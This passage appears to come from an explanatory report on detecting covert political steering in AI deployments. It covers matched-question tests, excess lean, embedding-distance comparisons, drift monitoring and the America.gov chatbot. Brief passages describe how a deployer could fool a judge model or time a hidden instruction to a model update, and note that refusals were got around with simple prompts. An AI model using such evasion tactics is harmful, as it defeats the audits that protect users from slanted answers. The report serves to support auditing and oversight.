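Mistakes would fall mainly on people engaged in lawful politics, because a classifier that looks for political instructions will tend to flag legitimate products that also use them. Anthropic's current policy lets it restrict a customer on suspicion alone, but a flag that is right 8% of the time is a weak basis for suspicion.

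Having people review the flags would help, but at half an hour each, 10,890 flags would take about 5,400 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for three people. In half an hour, a reviewer might be able to read a system prompt and find the website, but normally couldn't find out who pays for it.

The provider could instead make the classifier stricter. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1% and the sensitivity stayed at 90%, there would be 999 false flags and 900 true ones, so about 47% of the flags would be correct. In practice, a stricter classifier usually misses more real cases.

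Providers could also run a second check on the flagged deployments. If it had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, 810 steered deployments and about 100 innocent ones would fail both, and 89% of the remaining flags would be right. The two checks together would miss 190 of the 1,000 steered deployments. But the checks would probably share some mistakes. If both react to political language, for example, both would wrongly flag a labelled party chatbot. A better second check would look at something else, such as whether the website names its sponsor.

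Tips improve the odds in a different way. They don't make the classifier any better, but they give the provider a much smaller group to search, in which steering is far more common. Suppose outsiders report 100 deployments and 20 of them are steered. The original classifier would flag 18 of those and, on average, about one of the other 80, so roughly 96% of its flags would be right.

That calculation assumes that a fifth of tips are correct, but in politics many of the people sending them will have a motive to accuse. Party B would gain from reporting the renters' assistant whether or not anyone had steered it. Its complaint would be much more useful if it included matched questions and full answers that the provider could check.

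## Measuring political lean with matched questions

An auditor compares how the renters' assistant treats the rent cap and building subsidies by using *matched questions*, which are pairs of questions that differ only in which side they are about.

### Writing the questions

In the simplest pair, one question asks for the case for capping yearly rent increases and the other asks for the case for subsidising new building. A second pair asks for the case against each policy, because a deployment can argue competently for both and attack only one. The auditor then varies the task, asking for a short explanation, a list of evidence or a speech. The auditor asks each question several times because the answers vary, and starts a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. Asking twenty pairs ten times each produces 400 answers.

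The auditor also needs pairs of everyday problems to check whether the assistant brings up the rent cap unasked. For example, the assistant could mention the cap to a renter facing a 12% increase, and new building to a renter who can't find a flat. If it mentioned the cap in 30 of 50 answers to the first renter and new building in 2 of 50 answers to the second, it would be volunteering one party's policy far more often than the other's.

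### Scoring the answers

| Feature | What the auditor records | What a slant toward Party A could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Separate arguments and the evidence for each | Three developed arguments for the cap, three bullet points for subsidies |
| Hedging | Caveats, warnings and each "however" | "Critics dispute this" after claims about subsidies only |
| Refusals | Whether the answer does the task, part of it or none | Subsidies are "outside the scope of this service" |
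| Omissions | Which facts from a prepared list are missing | The cost of subsidies appears, but not the number of homes built |
| Sources | Whose documents the answer cites | Party A's briefings support the answers on both policies |

The auditor should list the facts before reading any answers, preferably with a supporter of each policy, because omissions are easy to find in an answer one already dislikes. The auditor should also do more than count citations, since a deployment might search for both candidates in a race and cite material about only one. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) separately traced what five models searched for, found and cited when voters asked about US Senate races.

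A judge, either a person or another model, then scores each answer. On a five-point scale, 1 could mean that the answer refuses to present the policy's case or undermines it, and 5 that it presents the case fully. The auditor should also keep the separate marks behind each score, because a long answer full of caveats and a short one without any can get the same total but indicate different kinds of steering.

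### Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the best-known test of this kind. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The nine types of task include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers on three criteria:

- *even-handedness*, whether the model gave both requests similar depth, engagement and evidence;
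- *opposing perspectives*, whether an answer acknowledged the other side;
- *refusals*, whether the model declined the task.

Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic treats the first four as roughly equal. Models with similar even-handedness scores differed on the other two measures. For example, Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

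Averages across so many topics can hide the kind of steering a patron wants. If a model scored 95% on every topic and a deployer then made it completely one-sided on rent caps alone, its average over 150 equally weighted topics would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. An auditor who suspects steering on housing should write dozens of question pairs about it.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five questions ranges from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, checked each response for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the tested model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without a good reason. The combined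 score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

OpenAI found little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, with charged liberal questions reducing the models' objectivity the most. Its older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case bias scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of political bias, but those responses include recipes, homework and computer code, so the rate among political responses could be higher. The test also left out web search, so it couldn't have detected slanted sources like those in Truth Social's search tool.

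### A rubric for slanted wording

Two answers can be equally long and helpful and still treat their subjects differently. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, from the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, lists 38 techniques that produce such differences, in seven categories: selection of information, framing, word choice, blame and credit, sourcing, deflection, and double standards of proof. Some are very small, such as writing that one side "noted" something and the other "claimed" it, or putting one policy's weakness after the word "but", where it undercuts whatever came before.

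The test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. It asks a model to explain how each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, in five different wordings, which gives 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 matched pairs of requests. One judge reads both answers in a pair and scores how far their rhetoric differs, which gives the Sentiment Consistency score. Another reads each answer alone and scores how directly it helps, which gives the Helpfulness Consistency score. The test uses both scores because a model can do well on either one and still answer poorly. It might hedge every answer, treating both sides alike without helping the user, or enthusiastically adopt whatever position the user requests, which is helpful but can involve different rhetorical tricks for each side.

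The researchers also reran Anthropic's test on newer models. The table combines their results, all with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
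| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

GPT-5.5 looks fair in the first column and much less so in the second. Asked about the harms of two religions, it wrote a ten-part critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering narrower criticisms of particular laws and movements. (Grok's 53% is not necessarily a decline from Grok 4's 96%, since Anthropic used a different judge and tested a different model.)

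A system prompt can raise one score while lowering the other. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer chatbot, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average barely changed. An auditor who measured only one score would have concluded that the prompt made the model clearly fairer or clearly worse, depending on the score.

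The percentages in the table don't show which side a model favours. A model that gave worse answers to the left on half the topics and to the right on the other half would score poorly on even-handedness despite having no overall lean. Helpfulness Consistency, despite its name, is an average over single answers, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other could score the same as one that half-helped both. To support an accusation that a model favours Party A, the auditor needs a separate score for each side.

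### Subtracting the reference model's lean

Suppose the renters' assistant averages 4.2 out of 5 when it presents Party A's cap and 2.9 when it presents Party B's subsidies. Its lean is 4.2 − 2.9 = 1.3 points toward Party A. The auditor then puts the same questions to a *reference model*, such as the same general model without the deployer's instructions, and gets 3.8 for the cap and 3.6 for the subsidies. *Excess lean* is the difference between the two leans:

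excess lean = (deployment's score for A − its score for B) − (reference model's score for A − its score for B)

= (4.2 − 2.9) − (3.8 − 3.6)

= 1.3 − 0.2

= 1.1

A positive result means the deployment favours Party A more than the reference does, and a negative one means it favours Party B more. A significance test is needed to judge whether a result of 1.1 is larger than chance would produce, because that depends on how much the answers vary.

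The assistant scores 0.4 higher than the reference on the cap and 0.7 lower on the subsidies, so most of its excess slant comes from treating Party B's policy less favorably than the reference does. The auditor should start by reading the answers about subsidies.

Subtraction also removes some of the test's own faults. The case for a cap may be easier to write, or the judge may score every answer about caps 0.3 too high. If the fault raises the assistant's 4.2 and the reference model's 3.8 by the same amount, it cancels out, but not if it affects the two differently. On a scale that stops at 5, for instance, an answer that would already score 4.9 can gain at most 0.1 from the judge's error.

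### Convovo's election test

A study published two weeks before the US midterm elections in November 2026 shows how misleading a model's measured lean can be without a reference to compare it with. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in races for Congress and for governor. The prompt told them to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding", according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Both models could search the web. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%.

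These percentages count only answers that chose a major-party candidate. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, examined the study's published data, which contains 1,437 answers per model (three for each of 479 races). GPT declined 313 times and Grok 375 times, and a few answers named other candidates. The gap is still large when all answers are counted, with GPT naming a Democrat about 75% of the time and Grok a Republican about 66%. Both models also usually chose against the local favourite in heavily partisan districts that leaned the other way. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

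Suppose a small firm builds a voter guide on GPT-6.1 Sol, adds no political instructions, and an auditor finds that it names Democrats 97% of the time when pressed. The excess lean is zero, so this result is not evidence that the firm repurposed the model. Suppose another firm's guide runs on Grok 4.7 and names Republicans in 60% of its major-party picks. Its lean is 60 − 40 = 20 points toward Republicans, while the reference model's is 92 − 8 = 84 points. The excess lean is 20 − 84 = −64, so the guide has moved 64 points toward the Democrats, even though it still names Republicans more often. Its deployer might have a Democratic patron, or might have been trying to make Grok balanced.

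The reference has to run under the same conditions as the deployment, as Convovo's follow-up shows. In a sample of 30 races, with web search turned off and the candidates' names supplied, GPT still picked the Democrat 24 times, while Grok refused 27 times and picked the Democrat in the other three. Across all 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441, compared with 43 for GPT, according to 林. The follow-up changed both the search setting and the names, so the effect can't be attributed entirely to search. An auditor who compared a Grok-based guide that searches the web with a Grok reference that doesn't would find a large Republican excess in a product nobody had steered.

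Grok's picks drew on a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and on the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. But Miyazaki and Thompson found that Grok relied heavily on the New York Times when voters asked about Senate races, so an auditor can't assume that a model will use the same sources for a different set of questions. Even the plain API may add hidden text to an auditor's questions. Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see or remove, and nobody outside the company knows what they contained.

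OpenAI objected that the study used a developer API and a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. The consumer apps for both models did refuse the question, although Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts. The objection is mostly right as a defence of ChatGPT, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore the study when auditing deployers, because deployers buy API access. The complaint about demanding a recommendation applies in both cases.

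### Forced choices and natural questions

Few voters tell a chatbot that it must give a definite answer. When the Algorithms+Elections Project had Americans ask their own ChatGPT accounts more natural questions, its judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. A forced choice, like the questionnaires in the persona studies, can also make a slight preference look total. A model that rated the Democrat marginally better in every race would pick the Democrat every time.

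Natural questions are closer to what users experience, but the slant in the answers is harder to measure. The Algorithms+Elections Project's judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Their ratings of personalised and ordinary answers differed by about a tenth of a point, which takes many answers to detect. The differences seemed to be in emphasis rather than in tone or sources.

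Tests can reach very different verdicts on a model's political lean even when their questions don't force a choice. *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, from The Decoder, reports a Washington Post test in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both perspectives in 93%. The two models score almost the same on Anthropic's even-handedness test. Both results are probably right, because a model can write equally good essays for either side on request and still present only one side when the user doesn't specify any.

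A sensible audit uses forced choices to find topics worth examining and natural questions to establish what users read. The auditor still has to guess which questions users ask, because the deployer has the logs. Anthropic's test and the Consistency Training test also evaluate one reply at a time, so they would miss a slant that builds over a long conversation.

### Pairs that don't match

One of the 50 pairs in the Consistency Training test is systemic racism and rugged individualism. The first is an injustice and the second an attitude, so a model that argues more readily that rugged individualism is good hasn't necessarily shown any political lean. Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel are also poorly matched, since one is a grocery chain and the other a restaurant chain. Pairs of real policies are rarely much better matched. If researchers have studied rent caps more than building subsidies,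 an honest answer about caps will include more evidence.

One remedy is to keep the policy the same and swap the party. The auditor asks about a building subsidy proposed by Party A and then about an identical one proposed by Party B. Any difference between the answers must come from the party's name or from chance. But this test would miss the renters' assistant, because its instructions favour a policy and never mention a party.

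Auditors can also ask supporters of each side to write their own half of a pair and to object to the other half. This removes loaded wording, but not real differences between the policies. Excess lean accounts for these differences better because the reference model is given the same uneven pair. It can still mislead if the deployment has documents that the reference lacks. For example, a tenants' advice service with a large library on rent law may write better answers about rent caps because of that library, without any political intent.

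### Who judges the answers

AI judges are cheap enough to score thousands of answers, and they are fairly consistent with each other. In Anthropic's checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on the even-handedness of 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human judges agreed with one another on only 85% in a similar exercise. But AI judges can agree and still be wrong, because two models trained on much the same text may both rate the same loaded phrase as neutral.

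Judges can also make errors unrelated to politics. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the two companies' judges on 250 prompts and finds that they disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A deployer could exploit a judge like that by having its product respond politely to requests for Party B's case without making the case.

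The size of a measured lean depends on who is on the rating panel, because human raters have leans of their own. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, but Republicans saw a stronger slant. Ratings also go out of date quickly. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the same researchers, reports that the raters judged Grok the most left-wing of the models available in late summer 2025. About a year later, a newer Grok was choosing Republicans in Convovo's test, though on a very different question.

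An auditor can reduce these problems by hiding which product wrote each answer, using judges from several companies, and having people from both parties check a sample. The auditor can also test the judge by writing answers with a known slant, swapping the parties' names in them, and seeing whether the scores swap too. If the judge gives 4 to an answer praising Party A and 3 to the same answer praising Party B, it has a lean of its own. But slants written for a test tend to be more obvious than real ones, so a judge that passes may still miss the slant in two accurate sentences about a rent cap.

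The same judge should score both the deployment and the reference. The Consistency Training researchers found that AI judges ranked models in the same order but differed in how much asymmetry they counted as bias. Scores of 4.2 from one judge and 3.8 from another therefore can't be subtracted to compare the two models.

### The dispute over neutrality

Anthropic's test defines fairness as treating opposing requests equally. OpenAI measures answers against its own written standard of objectivity, and even the example answers it wrote to illustrate that standard don't score zero for bias under its strict rubric. The method in the Consistency Training paper trains a model toward the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer.

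These ideas conflict when the evidence is uneven. Suppose most research found that one housing policy worked much better than the other. An answer that gave both the same weight would do well on a test of equal treatment but would mislead renters. The list of 38 techniques includes "false balance", presenting a fringe view as the equal of a consensus. A judge applying it has to decide which views are fringe, and the parties often disagree about that.

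The halfway point between the two sides moves whenever one side becomes more extreme. Consistency Training acknowledges that this midpoint isn't necessarily the consensus, and suggests that developers could aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who deliberate on policy. This would at least take the decision away from AI companies. But assemblies in different countries would presumably disagree, and a deployer could reasonably ask why it should follow any of them.

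Excess lean measures a deployment against a reference model, so an auditor doesn't have to name a neutral point. But if the reference model already favours Party A, a deployment with the same slant will score zero. A deployer that corrects the slant will get a negative score and may look as if it works for Party B. A high score also doesn't show that anyone broke a rule. Anthropic states that API customers don't have to meet its standards of even-handedness and may set Claude up to reflect their own values, within its usage policy.

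The formula also works for only two sides. Miyazaki and Hall tested which party five models recommended to invented voters in a Japanese election with eleven parties. Comparing every pair of parties would take 55 comparisons. An auditor could instead compare each party's score with the average for the other ten, then subtract the same difference calculated for the reference model. Comparing only the two largest parties would miss a deployment that steers voters toward a small one.

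## Testing a deployment against other models and its own past

To calculate excess lean, an auditor needs two sides and a score for each. The auditor can first run a simpler check, testing whether the assistant's answers differ from other models' answers, or from those it gave last month, by more than chance would explain. Black-box access is enough for both comparisons. Neither comparison shows which side a difference favours, so an auditor who finds a difference still has to score matched questions.

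### Comparing a deployment with its peers

Arbabi and Kerschbaum, who compared DeepSeek's own service with Amazon's copy, used a test with five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a suspected topic, the *target* (the deployment under suspicion) and several reference models from different companies.
2. A model writes the questions. In the study, GPT-4o listed sensitive subjects within the topic and then wrote open-ended questions of 10 to 30 words about each.
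3. The auditor puts every question to every model under the same conditions.
4. An *embedding model* turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
5. The auditor calculates how far the target's answers are from everyone else's, and tests whether that distance is unusually large.

The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. For K models and N questions, the formulas are:

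δ(qᵢ, Mⱼ) = 1/(K − 1) × Σ [1 − cos(eᵢⱼ, eᵢₖ)], summed over every other model k

D(Mⱼ) = 1/N × Σ δ(qᵢ, Mⱼ), summed over every question i

Here eᵢⱼ is the embedding of model j's answer to question i. The first formula gives a model's average distance from the other models on one question, and the second averages that distance over all questions.

Suppose an auditor compares the renters' assistant with three reference models on one question. The assistant's answer is 0.26, 0.30 and 0.34 away from theirs, an average of 0.30. The reference models' answers are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 away from one another, an average of 0.10. The result on one question could be due to chance, so the auditor repeats the comparison on a hundred questions and applies Welch's t-test, which compares the gap between the two averages with how much the distances vary from question to question. The test gives a *p-value*, the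 probability of a gap at least this large if the assistant were no further from the reference models than they are from one another. Arbabi and Kerschbaum counted a p-value below 0.05 as significant.

Embedding distance treats all differences alike, including differences of style, so the study adds a second measure in which a judge model grades each answer, for example from 1 (neutral and factual) to 10 (complete refusal or censorship). For each question, the auditor subtracts the other models' median grade from the target's grade, then takes the median of those differences across questions. Medians suit these grades because the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 9 to 10.

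To check that the result doesn't depend on a few odd questions, software draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. It does this 20,000 times, a procedure known as a *bootstrap*.

### DeepSeek, Meta AI and a control topic

The study ran this test on eight deployments, including two pairs that shared a model name: DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own service and on Amazon's cloud, and Meta's chatbot alongside the openly released Llama 4 Maverick. The last column shows how many points higher the target scored than the reference models on the ten-point scale, as graded separately by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

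| Topic and target | Target's distance | Reference models' distance | p-value | Difference in grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: DeepSeek's own service | 0.056 | 0.023 | Below 0.001 | 6 and 7 |
| China: DeepSeek on Amazon | 0.029 | 0.032 | Above 0.99 | −0.5 and 0 |
| United States: DeepSeek's own service | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.08 | 0 and 0 |
| Meta: Meta's chatbot | 0.052 | 0.027 | Below 0.001 | 2.75 and 2.5 |
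| Meta: Llama 4 Maverick | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.99 | 0 and 0 |

The US questions are a control. If DeepSeek's answers stood out only because it writes differently from Western models, they should have stood out on American controversies too. They didn't, which points to something specific to China. Four embedding models all led to the same verdicts on DeepSeek and Meta's chatbot. The two judges often disagreed about individual answers, especially on a four-point scale, but their answers also led to the same overall verdicts on every scale the researchers tried.

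Topics can still overlap unexpectedly. DeepSeek's own service also stood out somewhat on questions about censorship by Meta, which have nothing to do with China. Perhaps DeepSeek avoids the subject of censorship in general.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum tested whether the test responds to the amount of slant by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of answers to China-sensitive questions. DeepSeek's own service wrote 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers in a set, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the rest. The more DeepSeek answers a set contained, the further the model moved from the reference group on both measures. No set consisted only of Claude's answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the movement at 25% came from the slant and how much from training on another model's writing.

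These slants are also very visible. A difference of 6 or 7 points on a ten-point scale means DeepSeek was refusing or evading questions that the other models answered. The renters' assistant answers the question and adds two accurate sentences about a rent cap, which the same scale would probably grade as 2, for "subtle framing". Even a stronger slant might not show in the median. If the assistant scored 3 points above its peers on 40 of 100 questions and level with them on the other 60, the median difference would be zero and the average 1.2. An auditor should therefore choose questions on which the suspected slant would nearly always appear, and look at the whole spread of differences as well as the median.

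### Choosing the reference models

As with excess lean, the test can't detect a slant that the target shares with its reference models, most of which were Western in this study. One badly slanted reference model can also hide a milder slant elsewhere. In the table, Amazon's copy of DeepSeek faces a reference distance of 0.032 on China, compared with 0.023 for DeepSeek's own service. The figure is higher because the reference group for Amazon's copy includes DeepSeek's own service, whose answers are far from everyone's. A target has to be further out to look unusual in such a group. (Amazon's copy would have passed anyway, since its distance was close to those of the other ordinary models.)

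Arbabi and Kerschbaum suggest checking the reference group before relying on it, by treating each model in turn as the target. On the US questions, the embedding test flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot, with p-values far below 0.05. Neither judge model found anything unusual in those answers, so style is the likely explanation. The test therefore wrongly flagged two of eight deployments on a topic chosen because nobody suspected a slant. Arbabi and Kerschbaum recommend embedding distance as a first screen that takes little computation, with the judge as confirmation. They advise removing or separately auditing any reference model that both measures flag. Testing the reference models against each other can't reveal a slant that the whole group shares.

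Style is a bigger problem when the target is a finished product. A tenants' advice tool gives short, legalistic answers and cites local law, while a bare general model writes long overviews. Their embeddings will be far apart even if neither leans politically. A better reference group would be other tenancy tools, or general models told simply to advise renters. Nonpolitical control questions also help. If the tool differs from the reference group as much on broken boilers as on rent policy, the difference probably isn't political.

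The choice of questions can also mislead. A journalist who tries thirty subjects, notices odd answers on one and then runs the test on those same answers has picked the data to fit the suspicion. Running the test on new questions about that subject avoids this. The p-values also assume that the questions are independent, but questions from the same category tend to produce similar answers. This hardly matters for DeepSeek's gap on China, which is very large, but it could change the result in a borderline case.

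### Comparing a deployment with its own past

An auditor who has no suitable peers can compare the deployment's current answers with its earlier ones. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) do this by adapting Prompt Detective, a test that Levin and colleagues designed earlier that year to find out whether a service was using someone else's system prompt without permission. The original test compares answers produced under two prompts and estimates whether the prompts differ, while Kröger and Barkett compare answers from two dates.

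The auditor writes a few questions and asks each one several times on two dates. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, and the auditor averages the vectors for each date. The *cosine similarity* of the two averages, the cosine of the angle between them, measures how alike the two batches of answers are. A value of 1 means the averages point in the same direction.

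Suppose an auditor asks the renters' assistant how a city can keep rents affordable, three times in March and three times in April. Real embeddings contain hundreds of unlabeled numbers, but in this example each answer's embedding has only two, measuring how much the answer discusses protecting tenants and how much it discusses building homes.

| | March: tenants | March: building | April: tenants | April: building |
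|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Answer 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

The cosine similarity of the two averages is (1.33 × 2.67 + 2.67 × 1.33) ÷ (1.33² + 2.67²), or 0.80. To interpret this number, the auditor needs to know how much the similarity ordinarily varies, which a *permutation test* estimates. If nothing changed between March and April, the dates are just labels, and shuffling them should produce similarities as low as 0.80 fairly often.

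There are 20 ways to label three of the six answers "March" and the other three "April". Only the real labeling and the same labeling with the months swapped give a similarity of 0.80 or lower. The other 18 give at least 0.94. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which isn't significant even though the change looks obvious, because three answers per batch are too few. If the auditor had asked a second question and got the same pattern, two of the 20 × 20 = 400 arrangements would be as extreme as the real one, and the p-value would fall to 0.005.

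The software shuffles answers only within the same question, because answers about rent and evictions would differ anyway. With more answers, there are too many arrangements to list, so it tries a random selection.

Comparing averages makes a consistent push in one direction much easier to detect than shifts that offset each other. If a deployer's change made half the answers more favourable to a rent cap and half less favourable, the averages might barely move.

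### What the accuracy figures measure

Kröger and Barkett simulated a deployment whose operator changes its system prompt. They collected one batch of answers under a neutral prompt and another under a biased one. In some comparisons they left the prompt unchanged to see how often the test raised a false alarm.

| Experiment | Model | Changes detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
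| Religious | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 98% |
| Political | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 100% |
| Political | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 99% |
| Political | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 98% |
| Grok 4's own prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 100% |

In the religious experiment, a biased prompt might add that the model is a Christian who believes the Bible is true. The political experiment was meant to be harder. Each biased prompt told the model that it believed in one conspiracy theory and should let that belief guide its answers without mentioning it. Although the questions were about politics in general and never about the theory, the test still caught nearly every change.

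The results are encouraging, but the test conditions were easy. The researchers wrote most of the prompts for the experiment and kept them short, and five questions from GPT-4o per experiment were enough to get these results. The Grok test used the long prompt that xAI publishes, but with only one altered version, which made Grok a conservative Christian, so all 37 successes were detections of the same edit. The lack of false alarms in 13 tries is also weak evidence, because a test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce none about half the time.

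In every false-alarm check, the prompt stayed exactly the same. The figures therefore show that the test can distinguish a changed prompt from an unchanged one, but not that it can distinguish a political change from an innocent one. They don't show how often it would raise an alarm if a deployer asked for shorter answers or a friendlier tone. It would probably do so quite often, since Kröger and Barkett report that Levin and colleagues could detect even typing errors in a system prompt.

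The method also cannot detect steering that was present from the start. The organisation behind the renters' assistant wrote its hidden instruction before launch, so an auditor who began monitoring the next day would be comparing slanted answers with other slanted answers. The assistant would look more stable the longer the instruction stayed in place.

### Updates and false alarms

Deployments change for ordinary reasons. A provider replaces the model with a new version, a deployer corrects a mistake in its instructions, or someone adds a new rent law to the document collection. Any of these can change the answers enough to trigger an alarm.

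*Control topics* can help separate some ordinary changes, such as model updates, from political ones. The auditor monitors answers about rent policy alongside answers about deposits and repairs. A new model version will probably change both, while an instruction about rent caps should mainly affect the rent policy answers. The auditor can also monitor the base model through its provider's API. If the base model and the assistant change on the same day, an update is the likely explanation. These checks aren't conclusive, because a broad political persona can affect unrelated subjects and an update can affect political answers more than others. A deployer could also add an instruction on the day of an update, when a change would attract the least suspicion.

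Frequent checks also produce false alarms. With a significance threshold of 0.05, each test of an unchanged deployment has about a 5% chance of one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 daily tests is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. A year of daily tests would produce about 18 on average. Testing ten topics separately each day would raise that to about 180, or roughly one every two days, and publishing them all would mean repeatedly accusing an innocent deployer.

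The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For one topic tested daily for a year, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. The auditor needs far more shuffles to reach it, because even one match among 1,000 gives a p-value of 0.001. They also need enough answers to make that many different shuffles possible. With a stricter threshold, they will miss more real changes, particularly small ones.

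Comparing every new batch with the same launch-day batch could cause repeated false alarms if the launch-day answers happened to be unusual. Collecting a large first batch over several days makes this less likely.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses *e-values*, which are better suited to continuous monitoring. An e-value is a number whose expected value is at most 1 if the deployment has not changed. It works like the payout on a fair bet that the deployment has changed. The auditor starts with one unit of play money and stakes the whole pot on each new batch, so the pot grows when the evidence of a change is strong and shrinks when it is weak. If the deployment stays the same, the chance that the pot ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however many batches the auditor tests. The auditor can therefore check the results every day and stop at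 any point without raising the false-alarm rate.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints (addresses through which companies offer a model) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At over 4,500 checks a day, an ordinary 5% threshold would have produced more than 200 false alarms daily. The study used a much stricter one, reporting a change only when its measure was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded a fixed minimum. The researchers still had no independent record of what the providers had changed to check these reports against, so they wrote to some of the providers to ask. The method also requires the probability a model assigns to a token, which a visitor to a chatbot's website normally can't see.

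*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents B3IT, a method that detects changes to a model using only the text of its answers. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two or more next tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can alter which token it picks, so a few very short answers are enough to reveal the change, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest black-box method. Because such small changes can set off an alarm, B3IT is more useful for triggering a larger political test, which is too expensive to run every hour, than for identifying steering itself. It may also be hard to use on a finished chatbot, because it relies on settings that make the model's choice of words less random, and users usually can't adjust those.

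### America.gov

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about US government services. According to Stan's *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (2026), the White House's National Design Studio built the chatbot and the General Services Administration, a federal agency, runs it. It draws on about 29,000 government websites. Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, said that Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok power it, and Google confirmed Gemini's role.

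That day, a user asked whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election. The chatbot replied that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome, which contradicts President Trump. When asked the same question on 30 September, it answered, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections" (The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, 2026).

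The chatbot's answers changed at different times and varied between users. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reported that it began declining some questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch, including whether he had been impeached or convicted of felonies. The next morning, it refused to tell an Axios reporter and an editor in New Jersey who won in 2020, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had. Another colleague, in Florida, got different responses depending on how the question was worded. By the time Lotz (2026) published these results that afternoon in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, she was again getting answers like those from launch day.

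Fortune's headline blamed the White House for the first refusals, but the reason for them was never established. The Straits Times said it was unclear whether the administration had adjusted the settings. The White House told reporters only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information, and the General Services Administration did not immediately respond to Axios's questions about its guardrails.

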